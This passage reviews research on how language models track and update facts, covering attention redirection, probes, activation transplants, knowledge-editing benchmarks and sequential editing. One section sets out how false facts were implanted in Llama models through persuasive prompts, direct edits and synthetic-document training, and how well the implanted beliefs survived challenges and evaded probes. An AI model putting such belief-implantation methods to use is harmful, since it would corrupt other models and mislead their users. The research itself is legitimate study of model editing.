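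Interventions need random controls, because almost any disturbance can correct some wrong answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) replaced a model's last activation on yes-or-no questions it had got wrong. Activations from matched questions corrected 57.1 per cent of the answers, but activations from random questions also corrected 31.0 per cent.

Guo and colleagues ran such controls in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Removing the attention heads that most favoured old values corrected 38.4 per cent of old-value errors, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent on average. Some random sets corrected nearly 30 per cent, so the gap was sometimes much smaller than the average suggests. Changing the inputs to the keys of a single head produced a larger difference, with 75 per cent recovery against 6 per cent for random inputs.

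In the same small model, an update could succeed at first and fail later. Of 121 old-value errors, 39 occurred when the question came right after the update, and the other 82 appeared only after more text. Copying the update's key from a successful run corrected 93 per cent of failures when the question came immediately, but only 9 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. Testing only right after Noah moves the oranges could therefore miss these later errors.

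### How old values can outweigh a newer one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified transformer that has one layer. It answers with a value as often as it attends to that value. If the current value has attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, then

P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_k)).

Suppose the current value has a score of 1 and every old value has a score of 0. The current value always has the highest score, but its probability falls as old values accumulate:

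| Old values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the current value | 73% | 58% | 40% | 25% |

The model has lost no information about the current value in the last column. It simply has more alternatives to choose from.

The newest value may not have the highest attention score. Many transformers encode distance by rotating queries and keys, so the score varies with distance as a sum of waves. With a single wave that repeats every ten positions, a current value one position away scores about 0.81 and an old value five positions away scores −1, so the current value gets about six times the attention weight of the old one. If five more words come before the question, the distances become six and ten, the scores become about −0.81 and 1, and the old value gets about six times the weight of the current one.

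Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order in other ways, so this shows how an error can arise but not that real models' errors arise that way. If the old values had equal scores, each would also be equally likely as a wrong answer. With eight old values, each would then account for 12.5 per cent of errors, but the most recent one accounted for 44 per cent of Qwen's.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

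If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting that attention to the current value should correct them. In selected heads, Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of current-value to old-value attention by e^(2β), or about seven when β is 1. They used a fixed β in two models. In the other five, they adjusted β for each dialogue to reach a target ratio, which was about 55 to 1 in four of them.

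For comparison, they left attention unchanged and added a reminder of the current value just before the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the preference dialogues.

| Model | Original | Attention redirected | Reminder added | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
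| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed β | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed β | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

Redirecting attention at random positions changed accuracy by less than half a point on average, while pushing attention towards the old values lowered accuracy in every model. Attention to these words therefore affects the answer. At least 98 per cent of the initially correct answers stayed correct.

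But this repair is not a general remedy, because a program must first find the current value by following the fixed wording of the dialogues, and that program could answer the question itself. The repair also doesn't prove that attention drift caused the errors, since redirecting attention strongly enough to the right words can correct an error that has some other cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention hardly differed between right and wrong answers, yet redirecting it corrected 85 per cent of the old-value errors.

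### Readable information may already affect the output

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of nouns and actions, then 64 random tokens, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. When the models answered wrongly, a probe was right 19.6 percentage points more often than a guess among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe gave the new noun's action about half the time on average. A probe that detected only which action came last would have been right one time in eight.

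When a model's activations encode the right answer but its output is wrong, the answer was not necessarily lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows this with a small counterexample, adapted here to the oranges. Let Z be 0 if the oranges are in the garage and 1 if they are in the kitchen, with both equally likely. The last activation, R, equals Z. The model gives "garage" a score of 0 and "kitchen" a score of Z − 2, and answers with the higher-scoring location. It therefore always answers "garage", even though the score for "kitchen" still depends on Z.

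| Oranges | Activation R | Score for "garage" | Score for "kitchen" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the garage | 0 | 0 | −2 | garage |
| In the kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 | garage |

The model always answers "garage". A probe on R is right every time the model is wrong, but anyone who could see the scores would also know where the oranges are, because the score for "kitchen" is −1 only when they are there. No information has been lost between the activation and the scores. In terms of entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty,

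H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where S is the pair of scores and Ẑ is the answer. In the example, these are 0, 0 and 1 bit.

Using an update is therefore a matter of degree. When the oranges move to the kitchen, the score for "kitchen" rises from −2 to −1, so the model responds to the move, but not enough to change its answer. The probe of Guo and colleagues also can't distinguish a model that ignores the current value from one that ranks it a close second, because it reads the final layer, immediately before the model computes its scores.

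A decoder would have to do better with the activations than with the scores to show that information was lost before it reached the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two on 193 errors by a fully trained Pythia-1.4B and found no detectable difference. The activation decoder got 14.0 per cent right and the score decoder 18.1 per cent. This result is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because a random choice among the six actions in the text would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. With only 20 training examples per action, neither decoder learned much that would carry over to new wording.

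They found stronger signs in a task where models predict the value of a variable in a Python program. When the probe recovered a value from an error, that value was the model's second choice 29 to 41 per cent of the time. The probe did not do better than the scores in any of the six models.

### Representations that seem to go unused

Lepori and colleagues based their distinction between "inert" and "deployable" representations on a task with a hidden map. They arranged 16 or 25 common words in a grid or a line, then gave the model long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the map, or, for lines, sequences of neighbouring pairs. As the model processed a sequence, its activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until their arrangement resembled the map.

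The models continued the sequence reliably when it was already part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, although their activations matched the map about equally well in both cases. In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid, and had to apply it to another word. On the smaller grid, they got about 40 per cent right. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main problem.

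Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. But they did not intervene on the map in the activations, and their measurements suggest another explanation. When the words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the map less well. The model may have had a good map while reading the sequence but failed to carry it over to the examples, where it was needed. The task also involves no changes of fact, so it tests whether a model uses a state, not whether it updates one.

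An intervention can identify a part of the model that causes an error, which a probe can't do. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, and it answered 8. A probe could read the count almost perfectly from every layer after the input. In one late layer, the MLP changed the model's leading candidate from 12 to 8. Switching that MLP off changed the wrong answer, so the MLP contributed to the error, but the new answer wasn't necessarily correct. The probe may have read the length of the list rather than the count, since the two are equal when every word is the same.

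### Transplanting the state of a story

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested whether models use the information that probes read. A probe could find the count of a repeated symbol in all six models they examined, but editing the activations along the probe's direction at the last token left the answer unchanged in almost every case. Copying in the whole final-layer activation from another text made the model produce the first token of that text's answer every time. The direction a probe reads a fact from may therefore not be the one the model uses.

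They then transplanted activations between stories about swapped objects, using Gemma-4-26B. Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold the oranges, the milk and the hammer:

- In the original story, someone swaps boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3. The oranges end up in box 3.
- In the donor story, someone swaps boxes 1 and 3, then boxes 2 and 3. The oranges end up in box 2.

The sentence about the last swap is the same in both stories. Dai and Fan copied the activations at this sentence from the donor story into the original, from layer 8 upwards, and asked where the objects were. The text still described the original swaps. If the model works out the arrangement from the text only after reading the question, it should answer "box 3". If the activations at the last sentence carry the current arrangement, it should answer "box 2".

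After the transplant, 28 to 59 per cent of answers matched the donor story across six versions of the task. After a sham edit, which wrote the model's own activations back, 13 to 39 per cent matched. The matches after the sham edit are ordinary mistakes that happen to agree with the donor. In half of the versions, the donor story left out the first swap, so a model that fails to account for that swap makes the same mistake without any transplant. The versions in which the donor story had a different first swap are therefore more informative. In those versions combined, 37 per cent of answers matched after the transplant and 14 per cent after the sham edit.

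The model still reported the first swap correctly in every story, and it almost always gave the same location as before for objects whose location was the same in both stories. These checks matter because Dai and Fan had to discard an earlier design in which the last swap differed between the stories. That transplant changed all 144 answers, but the model also reported the donor's swap as if it had been in its own story, so the edit had replaced the model's representation of the text rather than of the state.

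Dai and Fan's experiment qualifies the finding by Tang and colleagues and by Oh and Demberg that models assemble the state only when asked. In Gemma-4-26B, the activations at the last swap carried at least part of the arrangement forward. But most answers did not follow the transplanted activations, and Dai and Fan tried the transplant on only one model and on stories with two swaps.

Written reasoning almost always reversed the transplant's effect. Dai and Fan took 40 stories in which the transplant had changed the answer and let the model reason in writing before answering. One reply was cut off, and 38 of the other 39 gave the correct location. The model wrote out the starting positions and applied both swaps again, which rebuilt the state from the text.

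### Steering towards a known answer

Researchers can also push the activations towards the known correct answer. Guo and colleagues did this at the final layer by adding the probe's direction for the current value and subtracting its direction for the wrong one. In Qwen, the share of the original errors this removed was 39.5 percentage points higher than with a random push of the same size. In Llama, it was 69.5 points higher. The same push near the middle of the models made almost no difference.

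A successful intervention at the final layer shows that the answer can still change there. It doesn't show that the model knew the right answer, because the researcher supplied it. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this problem with results from different stages of training. They steered Pythia models towards the correct action, towards the action that a probe read from the activations, or in a random direction. The figures are percentages of wrong answers corrected.

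| Model and training step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer fixed 80 per cent of the smaller model's errors, although the probe rarely supplied a useful answer. The high correction rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model knew the answers. The method is still useful for diagnosis, because a failure shows that this kind of steering at that layer can't correct the answer, regardless of what the model knows.

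Steering towards the probe's answer is a fairer test, since the target comes from the model's own activations. At step 8,000, this steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy over all questions from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent, because it made some correct answers wrong. By the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent. This gain doesn't show that the model would have used the information by itself, because an outside probe read the information and set the steering target.

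Researchers can avoid supplying the right answer by patching activations from one story into another. For example, they could take activations from a story in which Noah moves the oranges to the attic and put them into a story in which he moves the oranges to the kitchen. Lincroft and colleagues note that researchers normally repeat such a patch across many layers, positions and pairs of texts. If the model then answers "attic", the patched activations may hold the oranges' location or just the next word. There is better evidence that they hold the location if the model also sends someone to the attic to fetch the oranges and still says that the hammer is in the garage.

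## Tests of changes made to the model's parameters

Most of the tests so far put the new information in the model's context. To correct a fact stored in the parameters, such as who governs a country, developers have to train the model further or change its parameters directly, which researchers call knowledge editing.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, use the example of a model that still gives Boris Johnson as the British prime minister after Rishi Sunak has taken office. A common way to edit this fact treats an MLP as a lookup table. When the model reads "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", the activation at "Kingdom" serves as a key, k, and a matrix of parameters, W, turns it into a value that later layers use to produce the answer. The editor searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rishi Sunak", then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that links k to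 v. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the quantity to minimise as

λ₁ ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² + λ₂ ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and values of many existing facts, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The first part inserts the new fact and the second protects the old ones. No part of the formula covers facts that should change as a consequence, such as who is married to the prime minister.

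### Four measures of an edit

Researchers usually test an edited model in four ways, although many studies leave out connected facts:

| Measure | Example | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited fact | The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is… | Rishi Sunak |
| Generalisation to paraphrases | Who leads the British government? | Rishi Sunak |
| Consequences for connected facts | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Akshata Murty |
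| No damage to unrelated facts | Who is the president of France? | The same as before |

The measures need to be used together because a model that answered "Rishi Sunak" to every question would pass the first two, and an unedited model would pass the last. Questions close to the edit are the hardest test of unintended damage. For example, Boris Johnson is still married to Carrie Johnson and was prime minister in 2020, but an edit that replaces one name with another might change the answer about 2020.

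The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Many studies count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises results from *QAEdit*, a benchmark on which success can fall when the questions are phrased naturally and the model answers freely.

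### From single facts to their consequences

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to logical consequences. If an update makes a model mark "a viper is a vertebrate" as true, the model should also mark "a viper has a brain" as true. Its answer to whether a viper is venomous should stay the same, because being venomous doesn't depend on having a backbone. Earlier studies had mostly checked for damage with random facts, such as whether Chile is a country. An edit about vipers is less likely to disturb the model's answers on those than its answers on other facts about vipers.

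Hase and colleagues also made several updates in a row before testing the model, whereas earlier work had usually undone each update before trying the next. Making updates in a row was much harder. One method, a network trained to produce parameter changes, almost completely failed until they trained it on sequences of updates. They also found that correcting a model's mistakes was harder than switching its answer to another that already had a high probability. Earlier tests had used the easier kind of change, which made editing look easier than it was.

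Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from questions that require chains of two to four facts. They kept only chains in which the model GPT-J could recall every fact separately, then edited one or more of the facts. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three editing methods: MEND, which uses a trained network to produce the changes; ROME, which edits one layer; and MEMIT, which edits several. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

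| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Chain question answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model could recall every fact but answered only 40.5 per cent of the chain questions, so an edited model shouldn't be expected to answer them all. If GPT-J could combine facts equally well after editing with ROME, it would answer about 0.846 × 40.5 ≈ 34 per cent, but it answered 7.4 per cent. This comparison may still be slightly unfair, because the training data could state some of the original answers directly. For example, it might include the statement that Carrie Johnson was the prime minister's wife, in which case the model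 wouldn't need to combine facts, whereas no such text exists for an invented fact.

The result may also depend on whether a question uses the edited fact in its first or second step, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, "Who is married to the British prime minister?" uses the edited fact in the first step. "Who leads the country that contains the Lake District?" uses it in the second step and never names the United Kingdom, so an edit tied to the activation at "Kingdom" might not affect the answer. The paper also tests each step separately, which helps to distinguish a missing fact from a failure to combine facts.

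RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, covers more kinds of consequence. It has about 5,000 edits and tests facts within two steps of each one. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then checks six things:

- Nicholas now has Prince as a brother.
- The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's.
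- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas, because Prince founded it.
- The edit also applies to Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson.
- Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models, and the methods did badly on most of these checks. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, while edits to frequently mentioned people and places caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged, gave the best results overall.

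### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods can make far more edits before the model breaks down, but they still have trouble updating connected facts and leaving unrelated ones alone. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models answer freely and used another model to judge whether the answers had the right meaning. AlphaEdit, one of the methods tested, restricts its changes to those that should leave a large sample of existing facts alone. After a sequence of AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5 per cent on the edited facts, 55.5 on paraphrases, 8.6 on connected facts and 8.4 on unrelated facts.

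Their results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, include scores before editing. They also tested SCR, which stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the context when the model is asked a question.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Connected facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
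| ROME, sequence of edits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| AlphaEdit, sequence of edits | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR, sequence of edits | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

Ren and colleagues define the score for unrelated facts as agreement with the unedited model, but the unedited model would then score 100, and its reported score is 15.5. The scores apparently count correct answers instead, which would mean that the model lost about half of its correct answers to unrelated questions after editing with AlphaEdit, not 92 per cent of them.

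After one edit, ROME did better than AlphaEdit on connected facts and worse on unrelated ones. This may be a trade-off, since a change that spreads further through the model can affect both kinds of fact. In reasoning models, an edit could produce the right next word, but the model sometimes returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned.

Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, although MEMIT could make 10,000 edits at once. The researchers derived a rule for updating the matrix after each new fact that gives the same result as making all the edits together. Under their assumptions, the largest possible size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits with plain MEMIT, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number with methods that protect earlier edits. With the new rule, it stays below a fixed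 limit.

With this rule, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer to 91.3 per cent of the edited prompts after 10,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. But it answered only 49.0 per cent of paraphrases correctly and scored 8.8 per cent on unrelated facts. It kept most of its general ability, scoring 70.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 72.5 after 1,000 edits. On another dataset, ZsRE, the scores for paraphrases and unrelated facts were 84.5 and 37.2 per cent. The new rule therefore largely stops later edits from destroying earlier ones, at least on these prompts, but it does not ensure that each edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

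Even a model that passes the usual tests may have become worse at handling new evidence. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gave edited models documents about facts that nobody had edited. Some documents contained genuine updates and others false claims. For each question q and document c, Anand measured

M = log P(document's answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c).

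When the two answers differ, M is positive if the model favours the document and negative if it favours its memory. A model that judges evidence well should have very different values of M for different facts and documents. After a cautious form of fine-tuning made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the spread of M on false claims fell by 36 per cent, although the model's MMLU score was unchanged. Random changes of matching size had almost no effect.

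In a harder test, the model saw one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for each question. Its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent after the fine-tuning, and to 45.4 per cent after 1,000 edits with MEMIT. The fine-tuned model was also much worse at predicting ordinary text, so MMLU had not detected all the general damage. But Anand found that random damage with a similar effect on text prediction did less harm to the model's ability to judge evidence. An edit can therefore make a model less malleable later, even about subjects unrelated to the edit.

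Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits. They still scored 100 per cent on the edited facts, and their scores on unrelated facts looked normal.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

A model might repeat a new fact without using it in other tasks or defending it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

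- Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Some were false but believable accounts of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Some were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

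The researchers compared three ways to implant each fact. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For direct editing, they split a description of the fact into single sentences and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, then trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact.

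Slocum and colleagues tested generality by giving the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models usually applied the false fact in such tasks after prompting or document training, but not after direct editing.

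To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs set by a prompt but kept most of those trained through documents. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference to trained beliefs, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

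The last test compared the model's activations for implanted facts with those for real knowledge. The researchers trained probes on 200 questions to distinguish true from false statements. Whether a claim was implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted beliefs were the ones that collapsed under challenge, so this result doesn't show that a belief is robust.

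A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to separate the false facts from the true ones, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. With training on generated documents, the probes missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but detected most of the others. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have responded to quirks of the generated documents, such as frequent words for surprise.

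Document training worked least well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Such facts also needed more varied training data. For one, belief fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, while keeping the total amount of training the same. Warnings that the documents were false weakened belief in these facts but had little effect on more plausible ones.

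The comparison favours document training in one respect, because AlphaEdit was designed for simple links between a subject and an answer, not for detailed stories. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each sentence didn't help, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. Document training can also make the model bring up the implanted topic in loosely related conversations, a side effect that the tests of belief depth don't measure. Mixing in web pages and marking the generated documents with a tag reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

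*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine prompting with document training. The researchers trained a model to treat facts inside a special tag in its prompt as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they didn't withstand repeated objections as well as beliefs trained directly through documents.

### Facts written one after another

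Varied training material also helps when a model learns many facts in sequence. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (July 2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

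The tests included questions that required the model to use the fact. For example, a Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen, because the cold would melt the container. After learning the last fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it had learned from varied examples.

The difference might arise because training on varied examples stores a fact more securely, or because it does less damage to facts already stored. To distinguish these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the kind of training independently for each stage. The figures are percentages of correct answers about the first fact.

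| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The later training accounted for nearly all of the difference. When a model has lost a fact, researchers should therefore examine what it learned afterwards as well as how it learned the fact.

"Lost" may also be too strong a word. O'Neill and colleagues measured how probable the model considered a standard statement of each fact. If L₀ is the log-probability before the model learns the fact, L₁ just afterwards and L₂ at the end, the share of the gain that remains is

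(L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

In 54 cases, models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact by the end, but the median share remaining was 69 per cent. So a fact can leave a clear trace in the parameters after the model stops giving it as an answer.

The 69 per cent is a share of the gain in log-probability, not of the probability itself. If learning raised a statement's log-probability from −30 to −10 and 69 per cent of that gain remained, the log-probability would be −16.2. The statement would be about a million times as probable as before the model learned it, but about 500 times less probable than just afterwards. The remaining gain doesn't prove that the model could still use the fact. Training on many odd claims might make other odd claims in the same style more probable, so similar statements that the model never learned would be a useful comparison.

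### Facts that tend to change

Some facts, such as who a country's prime minister is, change every few years, while others, such as a person's birthplace, do not change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference affects how easily models accept new information. It compared changeable facts with two kinds of fixed fact, those with one correct answer and those with several, such as a country's neighbours. Fixed facts with several answers matter here because training data also contains several answers for a changeable fact like a country's prime minister.

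Each model was told to imagine that a fact it knew well was different, for example that someone else held an office. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model then gave the new answer.

| Model | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 71.8 | 65.0 | 58.8 |
| Alpaca | 73.4 | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Llama-2 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 39.7 | 39.3 | 52.6 |
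| Falcon | 44.9 | 38.2 | 61.0 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 30.2 | 33.1 | 52.8 |

Changeable facts were easiest to update in four of the six models, while LLaMA showed the reverse. Probes distinguished changeable facts from fixed ones with 74 to 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for a classifier that used only the wording of the sentences. The models therefore seem to represent something about whether a fact can change.

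Fierro and colleagues put the new information in the prompt and did not alter any parameters, so their results don't establish that changeable facts are easier to edit or retrain. The difference might also come from the kind of answer, since replacing one politician with another may be easier than replacing one birthplace with another, whether or not the fact can change.

### How these tests differ from tests in context

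In a story about Noah's oranges, researchers can find the sentence that mentions the garage and remove it or redirect the model's attention away from it. After a change to the parameters, the context has no such sentence about the previous prime minister. If the model still gives the old answer, that answer must come from the parameters, and many training texts may have contributed to it. The change also produces a second version of the model, and a probe trained on the first version may not work on the second.

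An edit can also change the model's answer to one prompt while other prompts still produce the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial if the model normally gives the new answer but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the question. It measures how often the old answer returns and how often it becomes more probable than the new one. These are old-value errors, but they differ from those in a long conversation, where both values appear in the text.

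Negation can reveal a different kind of shallow edit. If an edit teaches the model that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak, the model shouldn't complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is not" with his name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated prompts like this one and concluded that much of their apparent success came from shortcuts. A method may have linked "United Kingdom" to "Rishi Sunak" regardless of the sentence's meaning.

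The correct result can also be unclear. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the language spoken in Rome should change too. But if France took over Rome tomorrow, people there would still speak Italian. The answer depends on whether Rome has just changed countries or has always been French, and an edit that replaces only one fact doesn't specify which. In one MQuAKE example, an edit makes the engineer James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*. The expected answer treats Watt's employer as unchanged, but the edit may also change when he lived.

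Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true. For the inverse cube law, they can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. This gives the model and the tester the same standard, but if the training documents state a consequence, asking about it no longer tests whether the model can work it out.
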